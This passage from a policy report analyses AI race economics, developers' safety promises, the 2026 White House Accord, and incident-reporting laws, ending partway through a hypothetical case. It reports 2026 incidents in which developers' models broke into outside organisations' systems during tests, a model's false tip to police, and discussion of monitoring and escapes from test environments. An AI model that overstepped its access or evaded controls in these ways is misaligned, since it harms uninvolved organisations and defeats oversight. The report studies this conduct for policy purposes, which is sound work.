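*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825.

If one rule bound all three companies and maximised their combined value, they would accept the month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, which offsets the ordinary cost of receiving their money later. The required reduction rises by 0.005 when each company ignores its rivals' losses, and by a further 0.075 because of the contest between them.

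### What racing adds

In Gan's baseline, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 6%.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but an early arrival improves the odds half as strongly | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
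| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each company count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so a company that counts a third of the danger is in effect three times as responsive to the prize.

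One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, because each can still gain by beating the other. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter as far as it would fall under the common rule. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, since any of them could gain by speeding up again.

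Companies that agreed on a common rule by themselves might also face legal trouble, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Gan thinks officials can distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests a narrower step, which is to coordinate on safety research.

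Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. In the model, audits alone do not slow the race because a company gains as much as before by arriving early. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies would move the rest of their computing power into capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall to 54%, but a common rule with the same safety share would reduce it to about 4%.

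This case against audits is weaker than it may sound. A fall from 75% to 54% is slightly better than the model's result for one company that almost stops its research. Gan models what happens if auditors get companies to spend more on safety or make that spending more productive, but not how well auditors work. When safety spending becomes more productive, racing companies lose only 26% to 34% of the improvement by speeding up.

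### How much of the result is built in

These numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. He then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so, which means his assumptions partly determine the size of the contest's effect. The model shows how much companies would have to care about being first to race at the assumed speed, but not whether they care that much.

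The contest also explains a smaller share of the gap when the danger is lower. With a 25% risk at full speed, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, removing it second closes 20%, and the average is 44%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, companies would race at least as fast as Gan assumes even with no prize for being early, because they dislike waiting and ignore their rivals' losses. In surveys, AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5% to 10%, but those estimates are not specifically for a full-speed takeoff, which is probably more dangerous than the average case.

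A more basic assumption is that AI becomes safer with time. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, each month of delay would only add exposure, and even the common rule would not slow them down. Anyone who uses the model to argue for a speed limit therefore has to show that researchers would learn something useful in the extra months.

The common rule is also not the best policy for society, because it maximises the companies' value and leaves out both everyone else's losses in a catastrophe and the benefits to them of having better AI sooner. The model is more convincing about the direction of competition's effect than about its size. The prize and the disregard for rivals' losses both push a company to go faster than the group would choose, even if the prize is much smaller.

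### When companies can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, because the two companies in their model can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate *g*, where 1 is a company's top speed, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company gets ahead of it. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If λ summarises the danger of racing, then

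- the companies can keep pace with safety if λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β), and
- they can remain in a race if λ ≤ (1 − *g*)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain a slower pace, because the danger is too small to outweigh the profits from speed. Above 1, a permanent race is unstable, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival is racing. Between the limits, either outcome can last. Both companies would prefer the slower pace, but neither can reach that outcome by slowing down alone.

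Gan's companies race even at a 75% risk, partly because they choose one research share and stick to it. None can slow down on condition that the others do, or speed up to punish one that cheats. Real companies can do both, as can the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is more realistic in this respect. But even those companies don't always slow down when the danger is high. If the leader starts too far ahead of safety, it keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

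Companies can also punish a rival only for progress they can see, and developers use new models internally before releasing them. Suppose each company's progress stays hidden for six months and safety improves at half the companies' top speed. By the time its rival notices, a cheating company has built a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, companies will therefore keep to a slower pace only if cheating is detected quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

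In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, where a company that stops cannot restart, slow detection can lead companies to race until disaster. This is the only outcome if the companies also have little trust that their rivals are rational enough to stop. Faster detection does not always help. At moderate levels of trust, it can tempt each company to wait until it sees the other stop, so a partial improvement in monitoring can make an early stop harder to achieve. Even faster detection makes an early stop possible again.

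### More companies, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Gan gets a similar result for a different reason, which is that each added company brings its own computing power. In his model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four.

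In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies with enough competitors keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. A company that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, suggests that this helps explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. A rule that binds every company would relieve the pressure on each to keep racing. Their behaviour is therefore not proof of hypocrisy, though the executives may still be insincere.

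The two models differ in how much one company's restraint slows its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In Gan's baseline, rivals also slow down when a company makes a big cut, but not by enough to replace a common rule. He finds that a small cut could even make them speed up if the prize were worth less relative to the rest of their business. Officials should therefore welcome a company's restraint without counting on others to match it.

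In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limiting each company's resources always delays the technology, but the effect on risk depends on the number of competitors. Limits lower the risk in a crowded market but raise it when there are few competitors, because those companies would have spent part of the money on safety.

### If being first matters less

In all these models, companies gain something by getting ahead, but that gain may be smaller than executives think. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this about their own argument. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want, and wait for the rules to become clear. Some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first.

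In the payoff table, a company would have no financial reason to rush if rushing alone gave it 60% of the profits instead of 80%. It would earn $48bn by rushing alone, less than the $50bn it would earn if both companies were careful. If its rival rushed, it would earn $32bn whether it rushed or not.

The industry's history offers some support. DeepMind started in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, while Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started between 2021 and 2023, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The later companies reached the frontier despite the early ones' lead.

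But these newcomers started late and then moved fast, so their success is weak evidence of what happens to a company that moves slowly. A lead may also become more valuable once AI does much of the research, because the leader's better models would help it build the next ones. Askell and colleagues add that competition can be dangerous even if no company can win for good, since companies may cut corners just to stay ahead from one year to the next. Executives also act on their beliefs about the value of being first, even if those beliefs are wrong. Officials could learn more from how readily customers switch to a rival's newer model, because a lead is worth less when customers do not stay.

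## What developers have promised and what they have done

Developers' voluntary safety promises are a fair test of whether self-interest is enough to make them prevent misbehaviour, because the companies chose the terms themselves. If it is enough, they should keep these promises even when doing so is expensive and nobody can check. The incentives described so far suggest instead that a developer bearing only part of the harm and fearing its rivals will keep promises that are cheap or easy to observe, neglect costly work that outsiders cannot see, and loosen its promises when a rival gets ahead.

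Accidents are a less reliable test. Even a company that spent as much on prevention as society wanted would have some accidents, because eliminating the last few would cost more than it saved. An official can learn more from the company's conduct before and after an accident, such as whether managers ignored a warning and how soon they told the people affected.

### From the 2023 commitments to safety frameworks

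In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to let internal and outside experts test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024. The commitments included no penalties for breaking them, and the companies meant them to last only until laws covered the same issues.

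In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework would set limits on acceptable risk, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk within those limits. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

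Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that four more companies had joined since Seoul, and that twelve of the twenty had published a policy by March 2025. The other eight had missed the deadline. It is much harder to check whether a company would abandon a valuable model, because the company can avoid having to stop by not admitting that it has reached its limits.

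### The White House Accord

The newest large promise in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made the 2023 commitments, were not among them. The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

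1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
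4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the Accord morally binding, but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Two signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called it "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

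The second layer is useful because a company's own auditors can see confidential material every day, which outsiders rarely can. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the choices involved, including how often the audit team reports, how much sensitive information it sees, and whether it examines only the models or also how managers make decisions. A team that examined only models could miss a manager who overruled the testers. The Accord leaves these choices to each company.

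The third layer has a more serious weakness, which is that the company sets the standard it is audited against. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company's only control on its agents is that an employee reads a sample of their logs once a month. An auditor could truthfully report that this control is operating as intended, even if an agent could do a lot of damage between readings.

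Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement for outside audits a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules on who may do them, but the question is still a good one. The developer picks and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Competence is also a problem. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

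The Accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because they are due to be hired at least a month before the standards must be in place, an official should ask whether they had any say in the standards.

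In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation has an advantage because the companies know their systems better than any official and can revise a standard in weeks. The deadlines are also an improvement, because by February anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

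Companies also continue to make broader promises. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as commitments to a "human-centred approach" to developing AI. An official would struggle to name an act that clearly broke such a promise, but could easily tell if a company had missed the 1 January deadline for having an auditor.

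### Scoring the companies

Several groups have tried to measure how well companies keep their promises. In August 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed marking scheme and applied it to what the sixteen companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

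The eleven companies scored zero because they had published nothing that earned a mark, and they may still have protected their weights. A company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in detail, though a company with poor security has even more reason to stay silent. Both get the same score, so the study shows that the public cannot verify the promise, but not how many companies broke it.

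In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues compared twelve safety frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practice already used by any developer on each criterion, so the low scores cannot all be due to AI being too new for the standards of older industries.

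The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes a broader comparison called the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba a D−. The institute chose the indicators, and a panel that considered AI less dangerous might have given higher grades. The ranking is more informative than the grades, because every company was assessed on the same indicators.

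The survey most relevant to misbehaviour is the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. They looked up what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Some of those developers may have tested their agents thoroughly without publishing the results, but a business choosing an agent could not have told them apart from developers that had done no tests.

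The events of 2026 offer a rough check on these scores. OpenAI had the highest mark for keeping the 2023 commitments, but less than a year later one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, which shared the top grade in the AI Safety Index, disclosed four break-ins by its models. A high mark for disclosure therefore does not guarantee that a company will contain its models. These incidents do not show that high scorers are more dangerous, since a company that publishes a lot may also be more willing to admit an accident.

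Public documents are better evidence when the promise was to publish something. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published detailed safety information only some weeks later. In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. The dates were public, although the two sides could still argue about whether an "experimental" release counted.

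### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

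Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its 2023 framework committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In exchange, Anthropic promised more regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Google DeepMind's framework applies a milder form of the same idea, presenting its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry because they would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

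The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If a reckless company has already released a dangerous system, a careful one may add little danger by releasing a similar system, and may lose money and influence by holding back. A promise that a company would certainly abandon under pressure is also worth less than an honest statement of when the company would keep its promise.

Conditional promises could even encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep to a slower pace if each expects the others to speed up when it cheats. But this threat deters a company only if it would be worse off when the others sped up. A company that expects to win the race anyway may not mind if its rivals also lower their safeguards.

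The clauses do the most damage when several companies have them. Suppose company A releases a risky model without safeguards. Company B lowers its requirements in response, though it stays a little more careful than A. Company C can now cite two rivals instead of one to justify lowering its own. Each company has followed its published policy, but the public has less protection than before because the least careful developer gave the others grounds to relax their commitments.

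These changes fit the theory more clearly than anything else the companies have done. The companies themselves gave competition as the reason, so officials do not have to guess at their motives. The changes do not show that the companies have stopped caring about safety, and outsiders may learn more from Anthropic's new reports than they did from its old promise. But lawmakers can no longer assume that a careful developer will stop on its own if its models become too dangerous.

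### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that models from four developers had entered real organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face case first. Anthropic's four cases became public next, and CNN and *The Indian Express* reported the cases at Meta and Google, which both companies confirmed.

| Developer | When the public learned of it | Outside systems that its models entered |
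|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Those of Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | 30 July to 9 September | Outside systems in four separate incidents |
| Meta | Early August | Those of one company |
| Google | September | Those of three companies |

Nobody at these developers had asked a model to attack an outsider. Anthropic explained in its September 2026 assessment that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged the behaviour misaligned rather than blaming only the mistake, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions.

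The organisations that were broken into had not agreed to take part in any test. Even if an intruder takes nothing, the victim has to work out what the intruder touched, fix the weakness and perhaps warn its customers. This is a clear example of external harm, because the developer gets the test results while an unrelated organisation has to deal with the intrusion.

It is harder to establish who noticed, and when. Axios reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs in the weeks before the breach. Duball summarises a *New York Times* finding, based on company emails, that staff had raised concerns about the security of the models months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. If the account is right, employees had seen the danger, and the people who wanted speed had the authority to overrule them.

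OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first admission. A member of Congress had to write to Anthropic to ask for the key dates. UK government testers, rather than Anthropic, reported a separate incident with one of the company's models.

Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta's case became public about a week after that. OpenAI's admission may have led the others to search their own records, or it may have made admitting such incidents less embarrassing. Without it, they might have taken longer to find their own cases or to talk about them.

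The Accord's first layer refers specifically to models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that wording to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the company broke California's law on computer intrusion and cannot defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously.

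### Two readings of the same record

The companies' defenders can point out that all four developers admitted what had happened, although doing so did some damage to their reputations. Anthropic publicly called its own models' behaviour misaligned, which few manufacturers would say of a product they were selling. The developers investigated and made repairs at their own expense. A company that cared only about the next quarter's sales could have described each case as a minor technical fault, and might have stopped looking for others.

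The companies may also have gained from this openness. Hugging Face or another victim might have discovered the intrusion and announced it first, which would have looked worse. The law may also require companies to report some incidents. A disclosure that a company could safely have avoided is therefore better evidence of its honesty. Anthropic's call to the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip may be an example, although it came more than eleven weeks after the event.

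One critic, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that racing drives developers to make unsafe decisions and that the American people bear the consequences. OpenAI's emails, as *The New York Times* described them, closely match this account. Managers wanted tests done faster, and the resulting danger fell largely on another company.

The companies' fundraising plans also suggest that investors punished them only mildly. Ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, Basu noted reports that the company was seeking at least $30bn from private investors at a value of about $1.4tn. Anthropic, according to the same article, was preparing to sell shares to the public and could reach a value of more than $2tn, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Either company might have been worth more without the break-ins, and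 either might fail to raise the money it wants. OpenAI's chief executive also said that it would delay its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Still, a company that can plan to raise $30bn so soon after such a breach has not lost enough for prevention to pay for itself.

A developer can be honest about an accident and still have spent too little on preventing it, because its incentives are different before and after. Beforehand, caution delays a product to avoid harm that may never happen. Once the harm has happened, concealing it is risky. In 2026, companies responded fairly well to the problems they knew about, but did much worse at looking for them. Voluntary disclosure cannot make up for too little looking, because a company can disclose only what it has noticed.

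The reported incidents do not show how common such failures are. The four at Anthropic could have come from a thousand tests or a million, and a developer that has reported none may have contained its models well or may not have searched its logs. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report would therefore penalise those that search most thoroughly.

### What a good record would look like

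A good record would begin with promises specific enough that a breach would be clear. "We will protect outside systems during tests" is too vague. A company could instead promise that no model will run a security test until a named person has confirmed that the model cannot reach the internet, and that the company will notify affected outsiders within three days of learning of an intrusion. An auditor could then check the logs to see whether the company kept its promise.

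For each incident, the company would publish when the test began, when the first warning sign appeared, who noticed it, and when the company told the victim and the public. A disclosure date alone doesn't show whether the company was slow to notice the problem or slow to disclose it. If a warning sign appeared in May, staff noticed it in July and the company told the victim the next day, its monitoring was poor but its candour was good.

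The company would also report how many tests it had run and what share of escapes it catches. An outside auditor could measure that share by staging harmless escapes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor stages 20 escapes in a year and the company notices 12, or 60%. If the company also noticed three real escapes, the best guess is that about five took place. The estimate would be rough, because real escapes may be harder to spot than staged ones and three is a small number. Without this information, though, readers can't interpret a report of "no incidents", because they don't know how hard the company looked.

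When a company loosened its safety framework, it would announce the change before relying on it and state which models the old rule would have stopped. It could also point to decisions that had put it at a disadvantage, such as delaying a release because of a bad test result while a rival went ahead. One would expect even a company that bears a tenth of the harm to take easy precautions, so an official learns much more from precautions that require a real sacrifice.

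Most of this evidence is inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A company with a good record would therefore let a qualified outsider review the confidential details and would publish the outsider's conclusions, including the unfavourable ones. The Accord provides for this kind of review, but the published commitments do not require the company to release the findings.

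## Deciding what government must be told

A government that wants the evidence AI companies hold usually has to require it by law. Lawmakers must then choose which companies and models to cover, what the companies must report, how quickly and to which office, and how much the public sees. A poor choice on one of these can undermine the rest. California already had a reporting law when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

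### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's legislature then replaced the act's text with the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which copies most of California's definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

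The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet those duties. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is still a bill. It would replace state reporting duties by stopping states from setting their own rules on incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws the bill targets.

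| | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Models used only inside the company | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500m in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Incidents count; larger developers send a risk summary every three months | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents |
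| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Same as SB 53 | No section of its own |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, and of others that the Commission designates | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Largely exempt if the model never reaches the EU market | The EU's general whistleblower law |
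| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $50m in revenue and $1bn in AI spending over three years, and again above $5bn and $10bn | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Incidents count; larger developers send a risk summary every three months | No section of its own, but anyone may report in confidence |

### Drawing the line by computing power

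All four sets of rules use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The American threshold of 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training material. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American line. If reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25, the model crosses the line, because the American texts count later training as well.

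Training compute is a useful measure because a company can work it out before training begins, and officials can use it to exempt most of the industry without testing anyone's model. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. But officials want to know about dangerous models, and a model's abilities depend on much more than compute.

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

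Even if they did, the American rules would not cover many incidents. Anthropic counts as a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained a single model above the threshold, but it must report incidents only for models above the threshold. The law encourages reports about its other models but doesn't require them. For example, the model that sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police belongs to Anthropic's smallest range and was probably below the threshold.

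The problem will grow as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would need 10^26 in 2026 and about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027, and would be just as dangerous. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the American definitions do not mention the operations used for the large one. After training, the developer can make a model more capable by giving it better tools or more time for each task, neither of which adds to the count of training operations.

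Lawmakers therefore need a way to adjust the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds but not lower them, yet it would require the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would normally be a reason to lower them. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions in either direction, but only the legislature can change them. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Commission can designate a model below it if the model's abilities or reach justify that.

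### Size, spending or tested ability

Revenue is easier to check than compute because accountants already audit it. A revenue threshold also spares start-ups, which is why SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue over $500m. But the threshold can miss a dangerous model that hasn't earned anything yet.

Spending on AI is a better guide to whether a company is building a frontier model. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that tying coverage to investment limits the bill to a handful of companies and spares smaller ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). However, the bill's heavier duties apply only to developers that have some revenue as well as high spending. A developer that had spent $5bn on AI and sold nothing would escape these duties, including the summaries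 of risks from internal use, even though all its models would be internal. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, mentions that the developer SSI is worth $32bn and has about 320 words on its website, which shows how little a well-funded company may tell the public. Dropping the revenue condition would extend the heavier duties to developers that spend heavily but sell nothing.

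Tested ability is closest to what officials care about, but it is a poor first filter because a company would not know whether the law covered it until it had run the tests, and a company that tested carelessly might find nothing. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before post-training. It helps researchers forecast a model's strength, but it leaves out what the model learns from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

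A sensible combination would cover developers based on their spending, apply the incident rules to every model they train, and let officials add a company if tests showed its models were dangerous. Covering more models need not add much work, because developers would have nothing to report for a model that causes no incidents.

### What companies report

Some reports are due before anything goes wrong. SB 53 requires larger developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a summary of any such assessment for models they use internally.

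These duties leave companies a lot of discretion. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. New York requires slightly more, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days.

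Developers do not have to show in any of these documents how hard they look for misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three figures that they could report: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The second would be the most useful to an official dealing with misbehaviour.

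Other reports are due after a "critical safety incident". In California and New York, this means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

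A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but it injured no one and did far less than $1bn of damage. The FRONTIER Act removes the words about death and injury from the first and third items, so a company would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Europe's code lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with a five-day reporting deadline.

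California is already reconsidering its approach. In September, the governor told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards in November.

### Who receives the reports, and what the public sees

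California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and New York's will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. In Europe, reports go mainly to the Commission's AI Office.

The public sees much less, because both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and publish only anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. The FRONTIER Act would send similar totals to Congress and the president. Secrecy makes companies more willing to be frank, but it prevents a business choosing an AI agent from learning which developer keeps having accidents. If a developer's model breaks into an organisation's systems, the reporting provisions in these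 three texts do not require the developer to tell that organisation, although other laws may.

### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $2bn in annual revenue has spent $4bn on AI over three years. It has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only its own engineers use. On Monday 1 March 2027, an agent running on this model escapes from its test environment, enters the ordering system of a company that supplies hospitals, and changes some orders. At noon on Wednesday, the engineers confirm from their logs that they had lost control of the agent. The supplier spends $3m on repairs. On Friday 12 March, the developer learns that one of the changed orders left a hospital without the right drug and that a patient was injured as a result.

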